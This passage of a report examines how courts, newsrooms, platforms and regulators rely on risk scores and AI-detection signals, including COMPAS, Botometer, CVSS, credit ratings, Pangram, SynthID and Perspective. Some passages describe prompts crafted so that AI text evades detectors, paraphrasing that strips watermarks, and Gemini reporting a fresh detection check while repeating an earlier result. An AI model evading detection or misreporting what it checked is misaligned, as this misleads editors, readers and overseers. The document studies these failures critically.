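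These warnings are accurate, but a judge can't tell from them how much less weight to give the score. *Machine Bias* contained figures that might have helped. In a Florida county, only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of those who were Black as higher risk, compared with 23% of those who were white. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be correct because the base rates of rearrest differed between the groups.

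The court's distinction is also hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely under supervision has, in practice, usually decided to send them to prison.

The best defence of COMPAS is that without it, judges would still predict reoffending from their own impressions. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. But when Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), it was right only about 65% of the time. Groups of 20 online volunteers, voting on short descriptions of the same defendants, were right 67% of the time. Neither study made the relevant comparison, between COMPAS and judges at sentencing.

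The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. On its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* page, equivant now promotes a use the founder had once avoided, presenting the ruling as confirmation that the state can keep using COMPAS to aid sentencing decisions.

### Bot scores

Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University, rated how closely a Twitter account resembled an automated one. It used more than 1,000 features, such as when the account posted and whom it followed. Yang, Varol and colleagues explain in *Social Bots* (2023) that the early score was the share of the classifier's decision trees that classified the account as a bot. Many users took a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance that the account was automated, so the makers replaced the percentage with a scale from 0 to 5. On their website, they also advised against choosing an arbitrary threshold and calling every account above it a bot.

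But anyone who wanted to count bots needed a threshold. The Pew Research Center chose 0.43 out of 1 for a widely reported study in 2018. Two German researchers, Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, chose 0.76 and concluded that the share of bots following German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) examined how many humans such counts include. They ran Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including those of American and German politicians and self-declared bots, and assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts are bots. At a threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, those figures rose to 76% and about 90%.

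Correcting for known error rates doesn't make the German count reliable. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures for German politicians imply a detection rate of about 10% and a false positive rate of about 5.6%. With those rates, the formula changes the reported rise from 7.1% to 9.9% into a rise from 34% to 98%. The estimate is this unstable because the detector barely separated the two groups. The true error rates for ordinary followers may also have differed from those for politicians.

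Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked accounts that had been flagged as bots. They repeated the German study in 2019 with the same threshold, and Botometer flagged 52% of the followers. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. They also obtained the list of accounts that a study of tweets about vaccines had labeled as bots. Of the 121 accounts they could check, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and scientists.

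Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that research of this kind had studied only false positives. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because they checked only two samples of flagged accounts and could have mistaken a skilfully made bot for a human. But it does show that the published counts had little support. They also found a reason to distrust good test results. In April 2018, Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter at the usual threshold of 0.5. A year later it flagged 0.4%, possibly because its makers had added these accounts to its training data. That would fix the errors about politicians without helping other people, such as the woman who wrote to Microsoft.

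When Elon Musk tried to withdraw from buying Twitter in 2022, his lawyers used bot scores from Botometer to argue in court that Twitter had far more fake accounts than it admitted. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of the tool's developers, told the BBC that the lawyers had not contacted him first and had not explained their threshold for counting an account as a bot, which largely determines how many are found.

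Botometer's makers had a record of how people used the tool. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed its server logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which contain 250 million queries. About 2% of requesters sent 97.5% of them, in bulk. After removing automated traffic, Elmas found nearly 139,000 individual requesters, who mostly checked established accounts, especially ones that posted about politics or cryptocurrency or promoted something. The account checked by the most people in one day was Musk's, on 5 August 2022. The logs show which accounts people checked but not why, so they would fill in only part of a dependency map.

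Elmas also partly defends public bot-checking. By August 2026, Twitter (now X) had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on one day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. But platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, and the difference remained after Elmas adjusted for the bot score, which suggests that the people checking noticed something the score did not capture. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also think Botometer can be useful as one step in a human investigation.

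Some researchers now handle the scores more carefully. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) repeats its calculations at thresholds from 2.5 to 4, in steps of 0.1. For *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share false news, researchers inspected all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and kept them because some might be false positives.

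### Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68, a public dashboard, linked Twitter accounts to a foreign government, which is a stronger claim than calling them automated. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017. The dashboard displayed the hashtags, topics and links shared by 600 accounts. The project kept the list of accounts secret, partly so that their owners wouldn't change their behaviour.

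The German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three groups on the dashboard's list of accounts: those that the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" supporters of Russia, and people who amplified Russian themes, perhaps without knowing it. The team believed that at least 98% of the accounts belonged on the list. It considered this accurate enough for studying the whole network, but not for naming anyone. The accounts also linked to websites, which the team warned readers not to call Russian propaganda.

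Other material from the project encouraged a simpler reading. The launch announcement, the German Marshall Fund's *Hamilton 68*, invited journalists to use the dashboard to spot disinformation campaigns and described the aim as a "representative snapshot" of Russia's English-language operations. One section of the dashboard was titled "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls", as Racket News' *Hamilton 68* later pointed out. Journalists could foresee the problems, and Rothrock (2017) published a critique, *Tracking Russian propaganda in real time*, the day after the launch.

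In January 2018, Republicans called for the release of a memo criticising the FBI's Russia investigation. The hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo rose on the dashboard, and news organisations reported that Russian bots were promoting it. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff cited the Alliance in a letter asking Twitter and Facebook to investigate. An analyst on the project had told the Associated Press that this was the most coordinated effort since the launch.

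The dashboard could not support the headlines, even if every account belonged on the list, because it counted only what its 600 accounts posted. If they used a hashtag 3,000 times, that might be most of the hashtag's traffic or a tiny fraction of it, and the dashboard had no data from the rest of Twitter for comparison. It also couldn't show whether the accounts had started a trend or joined one.

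About six months after the launch, the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explained that the dashboard did not "track bots" and that its data was not a representative sample. Clint Watts, one of the project's founders, told BuzzFeed that he was no longer "convinced on this bot thing" (FPRI, *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation*, 2018).

Twitter had meanwhile reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. Racket News' Twitter Files article *Move Over, Jayson Blair* puts the list at 644 accounts. It also quotes internal emails in which the Twitter executive Yoel Roth objected that real people had been labeled Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse". Twitter did not publish the list at the time.

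The Alliance for Securing Democracy defended the project in 2023 in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018*. It blamed journalists and politicians for leaving out the context and said its staff had repeatedly corrected them. It also cited Twitter data showing more than 5,000 mentions of #ReleaseTheMemo by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign operations. This is evidence that such accounts took part, but the Alliance said they probably made up a very small share of the activity. The Alliance also admitted that the team did not review every account individually, although the original methodology had described a manual review of the final list.

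Hamilton 68 was of some use in 2017, when outsiders had little data on Russian activity and Twitter had not yet released its own. The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor covers official and state media accounts, which it can name openly, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Alliance for Securing Democracy Launches Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*. Anyone can therefore check whether an account belongs on the new list.

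### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, maintains it. The base score covers properties of the flaw itself, such as how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. Two other sets of metrics adjust the score for current threats and for the user's own systems. Most organisations use only the base score, because public databases provide it and the other metrics take work.

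A severe flaw isn't necessarily urgent. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 on an isolated laboratory machine may pose little danger, while one with a score of 6.5 on a company's public website may need fixing today because criminals are already exploiting it.

Rule-makers nevertheless used the base score to decide which flaws had to be fixed. Under the payment card industry's security standard, a merchant generally fails its external scan if any flaw scores 4.0 or more. In April 2019, the US government's Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity flaws on systems exposed to the internet.

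Two months later, FIRST addressed the problem in the *User Guide* for version 3.1, which describes CVSS as a measure of severity that organisations should not use alone to assess risk. FIRST had encouraged the confusion by offering earlier versions to IT managers who needed to decide which flaws to fix first. It also changed the names of the scores for version 4.0. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduces the label "CVSS-B" for a score that uses only the base metrics, so that anyone who quotes the score with its label also discloses that it omits the other metrics.

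A high CVSS score is weak evidence that attackers exploit a flaw. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, more than half of all known flaws score 7 or above, but attackers exploit only about 5%. Even if every exploited flaw scored that high, attackers would exploit at most one in ten high-scoring flaws. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking them at random. Checking whether criminals were selling an exploit on the black market worked far better.

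Most of the people harmed were customers of organisations that fixed the wrong security flaws first. The wasted effort was hard to notice because a security team that patches hundreds of harmless flaws on schedule looks diligent.

CVSS still had advantages. Software vendors used to describe severity in their own incompatible terms, and CVSS gave everyone a free common scale. A score is also available soon after researchers disclose a flaw, whereas a list of exploited flaws can grow only after attackers have used them. An organisation with no information about threats might reasonably start from base scores, which the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* treats as a common baseline built on worst-case assumptions.

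In November 2021, the US government's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 created a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and set deadlines for fixing them. The earlier deadlines, which were based on severity, remained in force. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed SSVC, a method that replaces a score with a decision about when to patch.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is AAA, and grades of BBB− or higher count as "investment grade". John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909 for investors, who could ignore the ratings if they disagreed.

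US regulators gradually required financial firms to take credit ratings into account. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating agencies' manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings to set how much capital a broker had to hold. Later rules used them to determine which debts money market funds could buy and how much capital banks needed.

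Under a 2001 rule, a bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of securities made from such mortgages if an agency had rated them AAA or AA. The rule made a top rating worth money whether or not anyone believed it. The companies that created the securities also chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that was too strict could lose business.

Credit rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds but far less with complex mortgage securities, and they underestimated how much a nationwide fall in house prices would reduce the value of these securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Many institutions had to sell the securities or raise capital at the same time because their rules all referred to the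 same ratings.

The agencies maintained that a rating was an opinion about credit risk and not a recommendation to buy. That was consistent with Moody's original product. But regulation guaranteed demand for the ratings, and the agencies profited from that demand.

Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which gave every federal agency one year to review its regulations for requirements to assess creditworthiness and for any reference to credit ratings. This review in effect identified, after the damage had been done, which regulations depended on ratings. Each agency then had to remove the references, substitute a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate, and report the changes to Congress.

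Finding the references was much quicker than replacing them. The regulator for national banks redefined "investment grade" in 2012 to mean that the borrower has an adequate capacity to pay, which the bank has to judge for itself. The SEC removed ratings from its main money market fund rule in 2015 and from a rule on securities offerings only in June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Act. The order covered only federal regulations, not state insurance rules, pension funds' investment policies or private contracts. Rating clauses in such contracts had forced the insurer AIG to hand over billions of dollars in collateral when agencies downgraded it in September 2008.

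Ratings may still be better than the alternatives for ordinary corporate bonds, where lower-rated companies have defaulted more often than higher-rated ones for decades. A small bank can't analyse every borrower, and a large bank that assesses its own investments has a reason to rate them too favourably. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, still lets banks use external ratings in countries whose laws permit it, and provides a separate method for countries that don't, such as the United States.

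### What the makers could have known

The makers' warnings were mostly correct, but they often came late or never reached the people writing the rules. They were also vague about what to do instead. "Do not use this score alone" allows any use that includes one other factor, and the judge in the Loomis case had several. Police have also treated facial recognition matches as proof of identity despite instructions to treat them only as leads.

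All these signals let institutions easily get a number from an outside expert. A merchant's auditor can check a CVSS score in seconds, while judging the actual risk requires knowledge of the merchant's systems and can start an argument. As with Perspective API, the appeal had little to do with accuracy, so improving a signal's accuracy won't necessarily reduce misuse and may increase it.

Most of the errors were also hard to see. An employee who fails a polygraph can't prove that they are not a spy, and a prisoner can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble on probation. The doctors on the list of vaccine bots didn't know they were on it. The errors in mortgage securities eventually showed up as defaults, but by then the same mistake was in thousands of portfolios. Makers who wait for complaints will therefore underestimate how often their signal fails.

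The developers of these signals could have found many of the dependent decisions much earlier. Northpointe knew that Wisconsin put COMPAS scores in presentence reports, which judges read. Keller and Klinger published their Botometer threshold in a journal. The payment card standard and the financial regulations were public documents. The Hamilton 68 team had invited journalists to use the dashboard, so it could have shown a few reporters a mock-up, asked them to write headlines and checked whether the data supported the headlines. Anyone who knew that spies are rare could have done the Council's arithmetic on the polygraph before the first screening test.

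Botometer's makers could hardly have foreseen a lawsuit over the sale of Twitter, and knowing that banks relied on ratings would not have revealed how many AAA ratings were wrong. Makers also did not always discourage the uses they knew about. Northpointe and the rating agencies earned money from the additional uses, and Hamilton 68's influence depended on journalists citing it.

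## How do newsrooms and online platforms use AI detection signals?

Newsrooms and online platforms use AI oversight signals to make decisions such as whether to run a story or ban a player. A mistake harms different people in each case, and only some of them can contest it.

| Decision | Rule connecting the signal to the decision | Who bears an error | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newsroom reports that AI altered a picture | A positive watermark check counts as confirmation | Whoever made the picture, the newsroom and its readers | A request for a correction |
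| An editor or client turns a writer down | A detector flags the text | The writer | Rarely any, and the writer may never learn the reason |
| Someone publicly names a writer as an AI user | A published text gets a high score | The writer | None, except a public reply |
| Substack shows a reader an estimate of AI use | The reader requests a scan | The writer | The writer can flag or remove the result |
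| Meta labels a picture | The file contains an AI indicator | The photographer, or viewers if a label is missing | Public complaints led Meta to change the label for everyone |
| A site warns or bans a user over a comment | The toxicity score passes the site's threshold | The user | Depends on the site |
| An AI developer drops a text from its training data | The toxicity score passes the developer's threshold | People who write the way the dropped texts do | None |

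### Checking a picture for a story

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters at The Intercept, an American news site, followed Google's instructions and used Gemini to check the White House picture for a SynthID watermark. Gemini replied that the file contained markers of Google's AI, and gave the same answer for a copy the reporters had cropped and re-encoded. They published a story based on those answers.

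The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) reports that Google then told the reporters it couldn't reproduce the result and asked them to try again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the picture shows her in tears. Less than an hour later, Gemini replied that a SynthID check had found the image was not made with Google's AI. Google never explained the discrepancy. The reporters hadn't saved their original prompt and had no other way to look for the watermark, so it is still unclear whether the original answer was a false positive or the last one a false negative.

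The story held up because the reporters had other evidence. They had both versions of the picture, and a lawyer who was at the arrest told them that Levy Armstrong had not cried. The White House didn't dispute the alteration. Only the claim about Google's AI was in doubt. A newsroom that had only Gemini's answer might have accused an honest photographer of faking a picture, or vouched for a fake one.

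Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a fault that it could reproduce. In *Warning*, Schenk describes opening four separate chats with Gemini and uploading two files to each, one real and one AI-generated, in different orders. In every chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Each time, it displayed a message that it was contacting a detection tool, so users had good reason to think it was running a new check. An editor who checked ten pictures in one chat would have received the first picture's result for the other nine as well. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault might also explain part of the confusion in January, when Gemini described the wrong picture, but nobody has shown that it does.

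Google had expected journalists to use SynthID. In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a portal that highlights the parts of a picture most likely to carry SynthID's watermark, and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. The list still existed in July 2026, and Google was telling everyone else to ask Gemini. Expecting this use didn't prevent the errors Lead Stories found, because they arose somewhere between the detector and the user's screen, where a test of the detector alone would have missed them. SynthID has also helped journalists. The Intercept cites a SynthID check that exposed a fake photograph of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

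A reporter who doesn't know which company's tool made a picture has to try several detectors. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, surveyed the detectors available after transparency laws took effect in California and the EU on 2 August 2026. They ran 243 tests across thirteen providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven providers did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified every image from its own company's AI tool. A reporter who gets a negative result from all six therefore can't rule out even the companies whose detectors they tried. The likely error is accepting a fake as real, which would mislead the newsroom's audience.

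### Screening what writers submit

Editors may want a detector because AI-written submissions can overwhelm them. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). By February 2023, AI-written stories had doubled that number, and the editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions for a time. Clarke doesn't run manuscripts through a detector, but he thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He also thinks editors who suspect a story is AI-written should reject it without accusing the writer.

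A quiet rejection protects the writer's reputation, but it also hides mistakes, because the writer doesn't know there is anything to contest. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, learned that detectors had flagged a sample she had written herself only because the client emailed her. The client told NPR that the results were not the deciding factor and that another writer had more suitable experience. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the results, but she has no way to find out. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas so that her writing will look human.

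Most of these disputes centre on the detector Pangram. The company names publishers as customers, and its *AI Detector for Publishers* warns that AI writing published by mistake could go viral and cause a backlash. Pangram's main argument for its detector is the false positive rate, which co-founder Emi (2025) put at about 1 in 10,000 in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*.

Outside tests support a figure of this order and agree with Jabarian and Imas's audit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which any flag was counted as an error. Epoch AI, a research group, tested an earlier version on 495 passages written before 2022 by bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists, and it flagged none. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 produced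 no false positives and caught 96.7% of the documents that were entirely AI-written.

The overall false positive rate can still mislead an editor, because the rate varies with the kind of writing. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation for that version, gives a rate of 0.01% for long-form creative writing in English but 0.49% for poetry. A magazine that received 2,000 human-written poems should therefore expect about ten false flags, whereas an editor relying on the 1 in 10,000 figure would probably expect none. A year earlier, Emi had given a rate of 0.05% for poems, which would have led the editor to expect about one. The company advises against screening very short texts, lists and writing that follows a template.

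The low rates also apply only to a verdict of "AI". Pangram can also call a text "mixed", and the editor has to decide whether that counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found a much higher false positive rate when "mixed" was counted as AI. A strict editor might count "mixed" as AI without realising that the published error rate no longer applies.

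Many writers now work with some AI help, which makes the editor's rule even more important. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* acknowledges that the detector can flag a writer's own paper if they used a lot of AI to clean it up. Whether that flag is correct depends on whether the magazine allows AI editing. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation also puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. An editor who screens work from abroad may therefore be using the detector where the company offers no assurance.

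Dishonest writers can often evade AI detectors. Epoch AI gave three language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detector Pangram missed 10% of the results, and 25% of those in scientific writing. Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, found that rhyme, repetition and archaic language led Pangram to make mistakes. He then wrote prompts to exploit these weaknesses, and Pangram classified 86% of the resulting 588 AI texts as human, the Reuters Institute reports. A clean result is therefore poor proof of human authorship when the writer has a reason to cheat. Editors shouldn't expect a miss rate of 86% in ordinary submissions, though, because those are unlikely to resemble Mantzarlis's texts.

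### Naming writers in public

Public accusations rely on the same scores, but far more people see the result. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland and Pangram ran the company's detector on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and found AI text in more than 9% of the articles. They also found it in the opinion sections of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, as CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) recounts. The study's lead author said that the team reported trends and accused nobody. But unlike Hamilton 68's team, which kept its list of accounts secret, the researchers published a database in which anyone could look up individual articles.

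James Taranto, an editor at *The Wall Street Journal*, used Pangram's website to check three of the newspaper's opinion pieces that a study had flagged. Requarth quotes the results in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*. Of the two pieces listed in the study's database as mixed, one came back as entirely human and the other as entirely AI. The piece listed as AI came back as 44% AI. One writer told Taranto that they did not use AI at all, another that they only had ChatGPT check their grammar, and a third that they had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text. The study had used an old version of Pangram, so an update may account for some of the changes, but a writer's reputation shouldn't depend on which version someone used.

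Other detectors don't always agree with Pangram either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the articles labelled AI as human, so more than a fifth of those labels would have changed with the choice of detector. The comparison doesn't show which detector was right, though Pangram has done better in most independent tests.

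In February 2026, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, named a journalist at *The Guardian* in a post saying the journalist was increasingly relying on AI. He cited nine articles in two weeks that Pangram had classified as entirely AI-generated. Two years earlier, Spero had co-authored a technical report that strongly discouraged using the detector as the only evidence in plagiarism cases. Requarth objects that a score too weak to discipline a student on its own shouldn't be enough to damage a career. In April 2026, after consulting independent computer scientists, Requarth withdrew part of his criticism and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by major models, even in short passages. He still objects to the public accusations and thinks the company's error rates may not hold in everyday use.

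Spero answers that readers deserve honesty about what they are reading. A long run of flagged articles by one author is also much stronger evidence than a single flag if the detector's errors are independent. They may not be, because an unusual style or regular AI editing could affect every article by the same person.

Mantzarlis considers Pangram solid for measuring a large body of text but is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. He told the Reuters Institute that an editor who suspects a reporter of using AI could try several detectors, compare the articles with the reporter's older work, ask how the reporter wrote them, and check the document history. He also said that detector companies depend on institutions that pay to make important decisions at scale, which he regards as the worst use of these tools. These companies therefore have little commercial reason to discourage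 such decisions.

Since July 2026, readers of Substack, a newsletter platform, have been able to run Pangram themselves. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that the scan works only on text of more than 100 words published after 21 July. Writers can test drafts beforehand and can flag or remove results they consider wrong, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026). This is an unusually strong form of appeal because the writer doesn't have to prove anything, but removing a result doesn't remove screenshots of it. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted in 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*, fears that one false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation almost irreversibly.

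Readers can also misunderstand a correct result. Pangram's percentage is the share of the text that it attributes to AI, but deBoer points out in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's* that many people think "100% AI" means the detector is 100% certain. Botometer's users had misread its percentages in a similar way.

A certification company called ProudlyHuman uses a gentler process. It combines several detectors' scores and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. If a text fails, the company tells the applicant only that it could not confirm human authorship, and the applicant can appeal. A false positive still denies the writer a certificate, but the company does not accuse them of cheating.

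### Labelling pictures on Meta's platforms

In May 2024, Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It relied on indicators that other companies' software writes into a file's metadata. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Removing a "tiny speck" with the generative fill tool in Adobe Photoshop was enough to trigger the label, according to tests cited in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

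The indicator was accurate, since the photographer had used an AI tool, but Meta's wording made a broader claim about how the whole picture was created. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta's concession that labels based on the indicators "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" but kept the same rule, so a retouched wedding photograph and a wholly invented one still got the same label. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) criticised this before Meta revised its approach again that September.

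Under Meta's current rule, when a post has signals that someone modified it using AI, the label appears in the post's options menu rather than on the post itself. People can also label their own posts, and in some cases Meta requires it. Putting the label in the menu spares photographers the embarrassment of a misleading label on their posts, but viewers may miss alterations that matter. If someone used AI to add tears to a real news photograph, the notice would normally be in the menu, where few people are likely to look.

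Software makers had intended viewers to see this kind of metadata, so Meta's use of it was no surprise. But they had not settled how much AI editing should make a picture "AI". The labels had already been on people's photographs for weeks when Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told The Verge that platforms should label an image as made with AI only if it is wholly AI-generated. Showing photographers a few edited pictures with the proposed label would probably have revealed the disagreement before the launch.

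### Toxicity scores, from comments to training data

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective API, suggested in its early documentation that the service's scores could help moderators choose which comments to review and readers choose what to read. It advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

*The New York Times* stayed fairly close to this advice. It used the scores to find comments likely to pass manual review, which let it open more articles to comments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as*, it also ran its own test of how the scores varied across identities and told its moderators the results. The moderators could then correct for a known weakness in the scores.

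FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used the score to trigger warnings and bans. Players could appeal to a human moderator only after they were banned. In a press release, Jigsaw presented FACEIT as a success and credited the arrangement with a 20% fall in toxic messages. Jigsaw was thus promoting a use very close to the one the documentation had advised against. Discourse's forum software offered a milder option, letting administrators set one threshold for warning people before they posted and another for sending a post to a moderator.

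The errors affected some commenters more than others. In early tests, which it published, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later research, reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that academic classifiers trained on standard collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Perspective also missed abuse in other languages, giving a Hindi insult a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

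Outsiders could measure these differences but couldn't tell whether the labellers of the training comments had misread the dialect or the model had picked up a misleading pattern. This was because Jigsaw didn't disclose who the labellers were or what instructions they had followed. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A moderator could therefore see a low score on a long comment that became abusive near the end.

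Researchers then used the toxicity score to study political incivility and hate speech, which are different from toxicity. In one comparison with human judgements of tweets by members of Congress, even the best threshold gave an F1 score of only 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect tool scores 1. In this research, the errors end up in published findings, which other researchers can challenge if they know the threshold and can still run the tool.

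AI developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text before training their models. Jigsaw knew about this use and recommended a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for it, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. But even a high threshold can't make up for the context that the score leaves out. The filter disproportionately removed African-American English, writing about LGBT people, and reclaimed slurs, which left models worse at understanding and producing such language. Unlike a gamer banned on FACEIT, who knew about the ban, people whose way of writing is filtered out of a training set never find out and have nobody to appeal to.

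Developers often graded the finished models with Perspective too. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better safety score because of that error. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool should be independent of the systems it evaluates.

The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained its model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic openings by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark, so a developer could have risen or fallen in that ranking without changing its model.

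Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool. It stopped accepting requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so researchers can still compare new tools with Perspective on those texts, but they won't be able to use Perspective to score new ones. OpenAI's free moderation service is an obvious replacement, but it could recreate the same dependence. Users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the scores without users changing anything.

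## How do courts, employers and universities use AI detection signals?

Since 2023, universities have been investigating students partly because of AI detector results. Courts have much stricter rules about which technical evidence they accept, but they have rarely applied those rules to AI detectors. Employers can reject an applicant over a detector result without telling anyone, so nobody knows how often they do.

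### What a court asks of technical evidence

A party that wants an expert witness to present a detector's result in a US federal court must meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It must show the judge that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable, and that the expert applied it reliably to the facts of the case. Judges often use five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy all five. Some states use an older test based only on general acceptance.

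The party also has to show that the exhibit is what they claim it is. For digital evidence, this often depends on the chain of custody, a record of who held the file and what they did to it. This record matters especially for a text watermark, because the mark consists of the exact choice of words. If a witness retypes a threatening letter from memory, running a detector on the new version reveals little about the original. NIST, the US standards agency, divides digital forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, most of which a screenshot of a detector's website leaves out.

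### Testing watermarks against a court's criteria

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) checked three text watermarks against the Daubert factors and NIST's process. Two, KGW and Unigram, divide a model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model more likely to choose green ones. KGW changes the division after every token, while Unigram keeps the same one. The third was an open-source version of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark.

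For each watermark, a language model answered 15 prompts twice, which gave 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens each. A small open model then tried to paraphrase each text 15 times, and Tamim and Khan kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. They also had the model paraphrase unwatermarked human-written texts to see whether the detectors would flag the results.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text, open-source version |
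|---|---|---|---|
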